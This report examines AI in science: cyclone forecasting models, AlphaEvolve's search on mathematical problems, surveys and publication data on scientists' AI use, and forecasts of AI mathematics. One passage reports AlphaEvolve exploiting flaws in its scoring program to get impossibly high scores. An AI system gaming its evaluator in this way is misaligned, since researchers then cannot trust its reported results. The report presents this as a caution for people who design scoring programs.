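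The model uses the two latest snapshots to predict the next one, six hours ahead. It then treats its prediction as the latest snapshot and repeats the process, covering 15 days in 60 steps. Random numbers in the input make each run slightly different, so many runs together show a range of possible futures. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the system made 50 runs at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The larger number makes rare events more likely to appear in the forecast. If a storm has a 1% chance of suddenly strengthening, 50 runs have only about a 40% chance of including such a case, while 1,000 runs should include about ten.

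Anyone can check a storm forecast within days by comparing it with the path the storm took. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as other leading models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind says this is equivalent to about a decade of progress in the field.

Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official 2026 forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' tracks more accurately, by as much as 30% five days ahead. It predicted their strength about as well as the official forecasts did, but the center's own HCCA, a tool that blends the best models and corrects their biases, was the most accurate on strength.

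The 30% figure needs some qualification because forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, as officials rely on them to order evacuations. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, the model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its early predictions also shifted far more. The official forecasts aren't independent of the model either. The center began using it in 2025 and added it to some of its blended forecasts in 2026, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

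The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center and a co-author of Google DeepMind's paper. The sample is also rather lopsided, because the September figures include no hurricanes. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only one Atlantic hurricane all season, Isaias, which formed in October. The model did well on that storm too. According to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), conventional models first forecast a track toward southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's forecast one from the start toward the western Florida Panhandle, where Isaias came ashore.

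The model can't explain why a storm strengthens. Scientists had thought that predicting strength required very fine detail, but this model works on a grid with points 28 kilometres apart. Google DeepMind says it is still an open research question why the coarse grid works, so meteorologists have a new problem that the model can't explain.

A system built for one scientific field can do well at one task and poorly at a closely related one. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI weather models have made remarkable progress in forecasting the tracks of tropical cyclones but persistently underestimate their strength. According to Lowry, the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm strength less accurately in 2025 than a simple historical average would have. A correction introduced in August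 2026 cut the error in predicted strength to about a third of its earlier size in tests on the 2025 storms.

### AlphaEvolve and the kissing problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch put a general language model inside a narrow search procedure. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring program. The language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions. The scoring program runs and scores each one, and the next round builds on the highest scorers. The systems generate their own data, in this case scored programs, as they run.

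FunSearch improved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of attempts by the language model. AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines and needs thousands of attempts. Stronger language models also improve AlphaEvolve's results, which was not true of FunSearch. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on Google DeepMind's own software.

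In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. On a flat table, six coins fit around a seventh. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions the answer is unknown, but mathematicians had found an arrangement of 592 balls, so AlphaEvolve searched for one with 593.

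An arrangement is a list of 593 directions. In each direction, the scoring program places a ball of radius 1 that touches the central ball, with their centres 2 units apart. If the centres of two outer balls are a distance d apart and d is less than 2, the balls overlap and the program adds a penalty of 2 − d. The arrangement is valid if the total penalty across all 175,528 pairs is zero.

The same rule works for coins. When six coins are evenly spaced, neighbours are exactly 2 apart, so the penalty is zero. With seven, they are 4 × sin(180°/7) ≈ 1.74 apart. Each of the seven neighbouring pairs adds about 0.26, for a total of about 1.85, and no rearrangement can reduce this to zero. The penalty is more useful than a valid-or-invalid check because it shows which failed arrangements are closer to working.

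AlphaEvolve raised the record to 593 directions. Its language model wrote programs to search for the directions rather than writing them down itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best arrangement so far. One slow request to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of arrangements. Computers round their numbers, so the total did not have to reach exactly zero. Once it fell below roughly 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could show that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

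The best proven upper limit is 868. AlphaEvolve did not help lower it, because an upper limit is a claim about every possible arrangement and this kind of search only produces examples. The system can't prove that 594 is impossible, or work on a question for which users can't write a scoring function. Georgiev and colleagues think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

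#### The work of setting up the problem

AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the 67 problems and improved on several. Georgiev and colleagues also published their failures and reported that preparing a problem usually took at most a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts put in significant effort over many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

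AlphaEvolve's search exploits flaws in the program that scores its proposals. On the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, it kept proposing highly irregular functions that the program's numerical method evaluated inaccurately, giving them impossibly high scores. Experts got much better results than other users, because good advice in the prompt nearly always helped.

AlphaEvolve sometimes needed only a small hint to find better answers. In one problem, it had to find a small set of points with a certain property, and at first it found only mediocre sets. The researchers then told it that a particular smaller size was possible, without explaining how to reach it. Its results improved immediately, and it eventually found several sets of about that size. Someone with an open question can't honestly give this hint, since nobody knows whether a better answer exists.

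### Where a general model is enough

The results of 2026 show that discovery doesn't always require a domain-specific system. A general OpenAI model produced the October release, mostly from one prompt to one agent. Many of those results were general proofs, which AlphaEvolve can't produce alone. General models also beat AlphaProof Nexus, a system built for formal proofs, on the obscure integer-sequence conjectures, although AlphaProof Nexus used an older language model.

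These successes still depended on Lean, a verifier built for mathematics. Without it, far fewer people would have believed a proof that no one could read. Mathematics also suits general models because most mathematical knowledge exists as text and code, which these models learn from.

Much of the evidence in other sciences is not text. A single weather snapshot contains roughly 86 million numbers, enough to fill more than 100,000 printed pages. A chatbot can explain how hurricanes form, but it has to run a weather model to predict where one will go. The measured shapes of proteins are stored as coordinates, and training on biology papers is a poor substitute for training on those coordinates.

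General models can find patterns in some measurements, such as DNA sequences, as well as in text. Claude noticed the repeats beside an unusual enzyme by reading raw DNA, and the pattern was visible in a piece short enough to fit into a prompt. The patterns behind protein folding and the weather only show up across thousands of examples, so somebody has to train a model on those examples. A general model could write the training code, but the result would be another specialised system.

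Too much specialisation can also hurt performance. Forecasters used to rely on coarse global models for a hurricane's track and on detailed regional models for its strength. Ferran Alet, who leads Google DeepMind's cyclone work, told AFP that the company uses the same model for hurricanes and everyday weather. That model beat leading examples of both older types on the 2023 and 2024 storms. This may be partly because hurricanes are rare, and training on ordinary days as well provides far more examples of the winds that steer them.

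### General models that use specialised tools

Developers can also let a general model call specialised tools. A chatbot that can run AlphaFold, for example, can get a predicted shape for a protein nobody has measured, whereas document search only finds what somebody has written down. The general model chooses the tool, prepares the input and decides what to do with the output. Claude did this with existing protein-design programs in Anthropic's binder experiment.

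More of these tools are becoming available. In August 2026, Google DeepMind released its weather model's code and trained weights, including a small version that runs in a free online notebook. An AI agent could in principle download the model and forecast with it. Alet and colleagues warn that the small version is only a demonstration and does not match the full model's skill.

Georgiev and colleagues linked three of Google DeepMind's systems to search for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction within a finite version of space. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, Deep Think derived and proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean code. In four dimensions, the proof involved more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof could not handle, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

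Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, survey systems that also include experiments, whose results change what the system does next. They expect AI to take over large-scale exploration and execution, while people remain central to framing problems and judging results critically. This fits the experiments on open-ended research, in which agents did the engineering well but abandoned their best ideas too soon.

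### Large Discovery Models

A tool-using chatbot still has to decide which of its ideas deserve an expensive test. The Large Discovery Model that Yu and colleagues proposed in August 2026 leaves that decision to the statistical model that works alongside its language model. The statistical model gives each candidate x a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). One common formula for the value of testing x is

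a(x) = μ(x) + √β × σ(x),

where a larger β favours uncertain candidates. Suppose β = 1, and the model predicts 8 ± 0.5 for molecule A and 7 ± 2 for molecule B. The test values are 8.5 and 9, so the system would rather test B. Its expected score is lower, but it could turn out much better, and the test would reveal more.

The system also takes into account how plausible the language model finds each candidate. It chooses x with a probability proportional to

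p(x) × e^(η × a(x)),

where p(x) is the language model's probability and η sets how much the test value counts. If the language model proposes A 80% of the time and B 20%, and η = 4, the system picks B about 65% of the time. With η = 0 it would just follow the language model.

Testing can't make up for poor proposals. Yu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the system's average result falls short of the best possible one, and part of that limit depends on whether the language model proposes anything close to the best candidate. When progress stalls, the system therefore asks the language model to widen the search. In one task, improving the training of a small language model, progress resumed after the search was widened. But AI researchers already used several of the techniques the system kept, such as the Muon optimiser.

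#### How the combination compares

General and specialised systems in biology and chemistry are hard to compare because they seldom accept the same request. Yu and colleagues come fairly close to such a comparison by running different kinds of search on the same tasks. In the antibody task, each system had 200 tests per target to find a good sequence of about 11 amino acids, out of about 200 trillion possibilities. In the molecule task, each system had to find a possible cancer drug that met several goals at once.

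| Task | Large Discovery Model compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antibodies | Language model alone | 18.2% lower binding energy, which is better |
| Antibodies | AntBO, a system built for antibody design | Competitive |
| Molecules | Language model alone | 62.4% higher combined score |
| Molecules | Standard statistical search | 63.1% higher combined score |
| Training a small language model | Language model alone | 2.4 times the improvement |

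Judging by the two molecule figures, the language model and the statistical search did almost equally well alone, so the gain came from combining them. The antibody results are less favourable to general systems. There, the combination used a weak language model and performed about as well as AntBO, which suggests that a general system can match a specialised one, but not that it does better. With a stronger language model, the combination might outperform AntBO.

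All of these tests ran on computers, and nobody made the antibodies or the molecules. The antibody scores come from a simplified simulator, and the method's inventors chose the tasks. The binder experiment is better evidence that a general model can produce something that works in a laboratory, but it did not include a system without a general model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much Claude added to the design programs.

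### Choosing a system

The right system depends mostly on what would count as an answer and how much it costs to check one.

1. If somebody may already have published the answer, start with a chatbot that can search. In OpenFrontiers, agents did far better once they could fetch published solutions.
2. If the question is a new case of one that people have already answered thousands of times by measurement, use a specialised predictor. AlphaFold's contest scores and the hurricane results are strong evidence for this, because the answers did not exist or were not public when the systems made their predictions.
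3. If the answer is an object and a program can score near misses, try a search system such as AlphaEvolve. Allow time for an expert to write the scoring program and look for loopholes.
4. If the answer is an argument, use the strongest general model available and ask for a proof in Lean. Expect most attempts on open problems to fail, as OpenAI's did for the October release.
5. If each check requires an experiment, use a general model that can run the field's own tools. When tests are expensive, it is probably worth adding a statistical model to choose them, though the evidence for that step comes from simulations.
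6. If nobody can say in advance what would count as an answer, a researcher should stay in charge and use a general model for the parts that are easier to define. None of the specialised systems will accept such a question, and Yu and colleagues exclude it from their definition of discovery.

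## What surveys and publication data show about scientists using AI

Researchers can also study AI's effect on science by surveying scientists about how they use it, reading their chat logs and counting their papers. These methods cover far more scientists than the famous cases do, and most of the work they record is routine.

### Seven hours a week

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half used it every day.

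About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments, over the past two years. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests them all. If AI doubles that number and the laboratory still tests ten, the backlog grows by ten a month. The laboratory will discover more only if it gets better at choosing what to test.

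Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not examined the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. It is hard to tell how much of the backlog is due to AI, because scientists had more ideas than they could test long before chatbots, and only about 46 of the 637 rarely or never used AI, too few for a useful comparison.

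Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and nobody timed the work. They had to imagine how long the week's work would have taken without AI, including analyses they might otherwise never have attempted. The team recruited people through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall notes. Fifteen of the 18 authors, including all three leaders, are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI to scientists. I expect that interest to matter more for the time savings than for the findings on the backlog and the checking, which are less flattering to the product.

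Other surveys gave quite different results. In a June 2026 poll by the journal Nature, 34% of respondents said they never used AI for research, according to BizPac Review (2026). In the Google survey, only 7% used it rarely or never. Among Nature's respondents, 23% thought AI was having a positive effect on research and 31% a negative one. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of the US respondents expected the tools to improve the quality of their work. AI use has clearly spread, but each percentage depends heavily on who answered and how the question defined AI.

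### What scientists ask chatbots to do

Chat records don't rely on people's memory, but each company has records only for its own users. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three authors work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. People asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests.

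Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of ordinary sessions and 48.1% of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Scientists surveyed for the study ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. Heavy use of AI for a task therefore doesn't mean that the task was holding the research back.

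In an OpenAI survey of 250 people, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and about 244 of them thought AI would bring it sooner. The 98% figure is a forecast, and it includes anyone who expected the discovery to come even a month early.

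The messages also show that scientists often ask ChatGPT to propose a direction when they are looking for one. When they have a specific research question, they typically supply the idea themselves and ask the chatbot to refine or evaluate it, so it matters a good deal how well chatbots evaluate ideas.

### Asking a chatbot whether an idea is good

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in chemistry and social science. They used a language model to extract the puzzle each preprint addressed, some background facts and the authors' hypotheses. They removed passages that revealed the hypotheses, then gave the puzzle and background to 26 language models and asked for new hypotheses.

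The researchers invited 112,101 scientists to judge five of these hypotheses about their own paper. About 6% (6,749) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They rated how novel each hypothesis was, how feasible it was to test, how likely it was to be true, and whether they would want to pursue it. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, output, citations and previous work involving AI, but the two groups may have differed in their opinion of chatbots, which nobody measured for non-respondents.

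#### Familiar ideas and senior scientists

The scientists preferred ideas that were likely to be true. An extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to pursue an idea, compared with 0.12 for an extra point for novelty. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel.

Bao and colleagues see this as aversion to risk, but it could also be good judgement. Someone who has just published on a topic has the equipment for similar work and good reason to think a similar idea will succeed. Either way, a chatbot could offer a wide range of ideas and the scientist would still pick the ones closest to what she already does. About half the scientists in the Google survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas.

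Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them no worse. The average effect was small. Going from the least cited to the most cited scientist in a field lowered willingness by 0.16 points, about as much as a half-point drop in the probability rating. When the researchers let the effect differ by field, the drop was 0.51 points in social science but about 0.12 in medicine and 0.06 in biology. Everyone knew the hypotheses came from AI, so the reluctance could be distrust of AI, or established scientists may already have plenty of projects of their own. Separating these explanations would require a test that hid the source.

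#### Models that rarely say no

One of the two meanings of "no" in the study's title refers to null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where humans had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. This matters because finding that a treatment doesn't work, or that a suspected cause isn't one, can be important. Michelson and Morley's failure to detect the ether was such a finding.

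Models also had trouble rejecting weak ideas. The researchers had three models rate the hypotheses on the scale the scientists had used. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, and encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

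A favourable answer from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that an idea is good. If 20% of a scientist's ideas are good, and a chatbot gives favourable answers to 90% of the good ones and 80% of the others, a favourable answer raises the chance that an idea is good from 20% to only 22%.

Asking a chatbot which of two ideas is better may help. When the researchers did this, the models' choices matched the scientists' on 53–61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The choices sometimes changed when the same question was worded differently, so it is worth asking more than once. It is probably more useful to ask for the strongest objection to the idea, or for an experiment that could prove it wrong, because the scientist can judge the answer herself.

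The weakness may not be permanent. The researchers trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings, and in 69% of biology pairs it picked the idea that a scientist considered more novel. The judges that did badly were 2025 models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and newer ones may be tougher. Hypotheses from models that reason before answering were as varied as those from the human authors, which is more encouraging than the convergence other researchers found in the "hypothesis hivemind" experiment.

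No one in the study tested the hypotheses in a laboratory. A scientist's rating is an informed guess, and experts can reject an idea that later proves right. James Evans, a co-author, is affiliated with Google.

### More papers on fewer topics

Evans also co-wrote the largest study of how AI use shows up in scientific publications. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025.

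1. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. It flagged 310,957, or 0.75% of the total, and agreed fairly well with experts who labelled a sample.
2. They compared the careers of scientists who had used AI with those of scientists who had not.
3. They turned each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together.
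4. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measured how much of the space each batch covered.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead their own project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't. AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and later papers that built on the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues think the main reason for this narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws scientists towards the same well-measured problems and away from questions where data are scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

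None of this establishes that AI caused the differences. Well-funded groups with large data sets can adopt AI more easily, and they would publish more anyway. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for those who used AI. They take this as a sign that AI itself contributes, but acknowledge that they cannot fully identify cause and effect. Matching people on their early papers doesn't remove later differences in funding, colleagues or ambition.

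Part of the gap may also come from how the study classifies scientists. Its career analysis counts anyone who has ever published an AI paper as an AI user. Suppose every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, and AI had no effect on productivity. A scientist with five papers would have about a 4% chance of being counted as an AI user, and one with 50 papers about a 31% chance. AI users would look more productive only because people who publish more have more chances to be counted as AI users.

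The narrowing is also easy to overstate. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers and does not measure a change in the range of topics across science as a whole. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to the papers they would have written anyway, that overall range might not have shrunk. Papers that share a method also tend to share vocabulary, which could make their subjects look more similar than they are.

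Most of the study's evidence also predates chatbots. The methods it found most often include older statistical techniques and image-recognition networks, and it describes its results on language models as preliminary. Bao and colleagues looked for more recent changes in 39 million papers from medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that report no null result or expectation had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The rise is consistent with models rarely proposing null hypotheses, but other things also changed after 2022, and the researchers do not know which papers involved a chatbot.

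### The materials study that MIT disavowed

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to provide the missing evidence about cause. It described a large US company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists, giving it to teams in random order. Random assignment should even out differences in talent or funding between the groups. Toner-Rodgers claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

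The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered the findings, and the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu called the paper "fantastic", according to Futurism. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and wanted the paper withdrawn. The author, a former doctoral student, had left MIT. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, whom the student had thanked in the paper for their guidance, said nobody should rely on the findings. MIT cited privacy rules and did not disclose its review's conclusions about the student.

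The paper had been public for about six months by then, and other work already relied on it. Quanta Magazine had to add a note to an article it had published two weeks before MIT's statement. The 44% figure still deserves a warning wherever it appears, because readers who find it in an older article or a chatbot's answer may never see the correction.

### Why faster work is hard to convert into discoveries

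A survey of a few hundred people can show their habits, how much time they think they save and where their work gets stuck, because every respondent has something to report. Fundamental results are too rare to study this way. If one scientist in 1,000 produced such a result each year, the 637 people in the Google survey would together average fewer than one a year.

A randomised trial would face the same difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubled the rate, researchers would need about 23 fundamental results in the group without AI, which means following roughly 23,000 scientists in each group for a year. They could run a smaller trial by counting something more common, such as papers or new compounds, but then they would have to show that more of these leads to more fundamental results. The large rise in output that Hao and colleagues report does not show this, because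 a scientist can publish three times as many papers without any of them changing what others can do.

A large enough change would be visible without a trial. Mathematicians noticed without a survey that problems open for decades had been solved within a few months in 2026. Scientists in the Google survey report having more hypotheses than they can test, so any similar acceleration in the experimental sciences would take longer to appear. Experts would then need more years to agree on which results were fundamental.

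## Forecasts of AI discovery and how they have fared

Fundamental results are too rare to count in surveys, but people can predict when one will arrive and check the prediction later. Many people made such predictions about the mathematical problems that AI helped solve in 2026, and most expected the solutions to come years or decades later than they did.

### Dated predictions about mathematics

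The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The experts' median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

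Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, lists several later forecasts that the Riemann proof overtook, including one by Terence Tao. Others appear on a page that Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, opened in 2021. In a small play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, traders bought shares that pay out if an answer is right, so the price works as a probability. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) contains the company's own forecast. The earliest forecast comes from an interview with the founders of Harmonic, which builds mathematical AI, summarised in *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*.

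| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic's founders | About 2024 | People and AI together solve a Millennium problem by 2028 and Riemann by 2029 | Both in 2026 |
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | Next Millennium solution: July 2030 (median) | September 2026 |
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | Proof that Navier–Stokes flow can break down: 2081 (median) | September 2026 |
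| OpenAI | November 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | Significant ones from May 2026 |
| Play-money traders | February 2026 | 75% chance of no Riemann proof by 2028 | Proof in November 2026 |
| Terence Tao | 2026 | AI-assisted Riemann proof in about 2050 | Proof in November 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters, wave 13 | 2026 | 10% chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year | Riemann in November 2026 |

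OpenAI's error is the most surprising, because the company could see its own unreleased models. It had said its forecast could be wrong, and its model disproved the unit-distance conjecture about six months later. Anthropic also failed to anticipate the Riemann proof. On 10 August, its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) called the request to prove the hypothesis "an unreasonable challenge". Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That described the August result fairly, but the proof came about three months later.

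The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised people even after the results of September and October. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) described the proof as a huge surprise, even though he had already called the October release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics.

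On 18 August, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He was wrong about when one would appear but anticipated what such a proof might look like.

A list like this exaggerates the error somewhat, because people quote the worst forecasts after a surprise. The Metaculus and LEAP forecasts are better evidence because both were published beforehand. Metaculus users had given a one-in-four chance of a Millennium solution before March 2028, so they had not ruled out an early one.

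### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters often use the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the Riemann proof counts as a solution, the superforecasters' 10% forecast scores 0.81, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The many forecasts that missed in the same direction are stronger evidence, but these misses are not independent. Most of them probably happened because the models improved faster than people expected.

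Some forecasts that look bad may still score well. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took seven the one time it awarded the prize. A solution from September 2026 therefore cannot count by the end of 2027. Mayland had read the rules and gave a 2% chance that a solution would count by then, which should earn him a nearly perfect score of 0.0004.

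Mayland gave a probability of 40% for 2030, twice the median for both experts and superforecasters. He was influenced by Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and its partners were close to solving one of the problems and would do so within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes 20 months after that statement. LEAP's more sceptical respondents could cite the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

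A second complication is that LEAP's judges must agree that AI's contribution "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, has a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that, by his own account, is far from ready. If it turns out to be right, the judges could reasonably say that people would have proved the hypothesis without AI.

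### Why the forecasts were too slow

Many LEAP forecasters who gave low probabilities reasoned from history. People had solved one Millennium problem in 25 years, and at that rate the chance of solving another in five years is about 18%. The two-year rule leaves only about three years for a solution that could count by 2030, which lowers the chance to 12%. The median expert's forecast of 20% therefore implies that AI would speed up progress only modestly.

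That historical rate came from a small number of specialists who could each think about only one problem at a time, so it is a poor guide once a company can put about 10,000 agents on a single problem for several days.

Forecasters who gave low estimates also thought that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that language models could not make. In March 2026, Tao similarly said mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may well contain such a connection. If it does, the forecasters were right that the problem needed a conceptual breakthrough, but they underestimated the models.

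The last reason is that forecasters gave too much weight to what models could do at the time. In the summer of 2025, models solved fewer than 10% of FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, and several LEAP respondents cited this as grounds for doubt. GPT-6 Astra later reached 98%.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress outside mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Experts expected this length to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Benchmark results also outpaced most near-term expectations in an earlier round, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters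 Think About the Future of AI Research*.

### Whether biology and physics will bring the same surprise

There is a good argument that other sciences will follow mathematics. The forecasters' mistakes on software suggest that they underestimated AI's general reasoning, which scientists need in every field. Theoretical physics already looks rather like mathematics, since Astra solved 49 of 50 research calculations. Biologists who say their problems are too deep for a language model are making an argument that failed in number theory.

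The argument against it is that mathematicians can check results instantly. Yudkowsky, who thinks the Riemann proof is an alarming sign, expects its methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". Much of biology can't be definitely tested, or can be only after years of experiments. Williams suggests that the ability to prove the hardest theorems may not generalise far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. The title of Epoch AI's interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, suggests that AI's abilities could stay uneven even within mathematics.

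An older forecasting tournament helps distinguish between the two explanations. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters had made in 2022. The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. People who underestimate progress in AI therefore do not always underestimate progress in technology generally. Climate technology, like medicine, depends on making and testing physical things.

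A model could get around slow experiments if it could predict their results. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests this kind of ability. In some of its questions, the model is given a research problem and must pick which of several approaches will achieve a stated result by a given date, with wrong answers designed to fool an expert. Skill at scientific reasoning did not reliably carry over to forecasting. This is evidence against replacing experiments with model predictions, at least for the models of early 2026.

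OpenAI has also become more cautious about open-ended research, even as its models exceeded its forecast for discoveries. In October 2025, it aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, it now expects AI, working alongside people, to do "a significant fraction" of its research by then. The change may reflect technical difficulties or a different view of what society wants.

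In biology and physics, forecasts of when AI will design a working molecule, finish a hard calculation or suggest the right hypothesis therefore probably also give dates that are too late. The same error is much less likely in forecasts of when a drug will win approval or when an experiment will confirm a theory of gravity.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known forecast for biology is in Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each work faster than a person. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

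Amodei does not think intelligence can solve everything at once. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns and asks how much an extra unit of intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. He lists five limits:

- Cells, animals and machines run at their own speed.
- Sometimes the necessary data do not exist.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and the need for consent slow things down.
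- Physical laws rule some things out.

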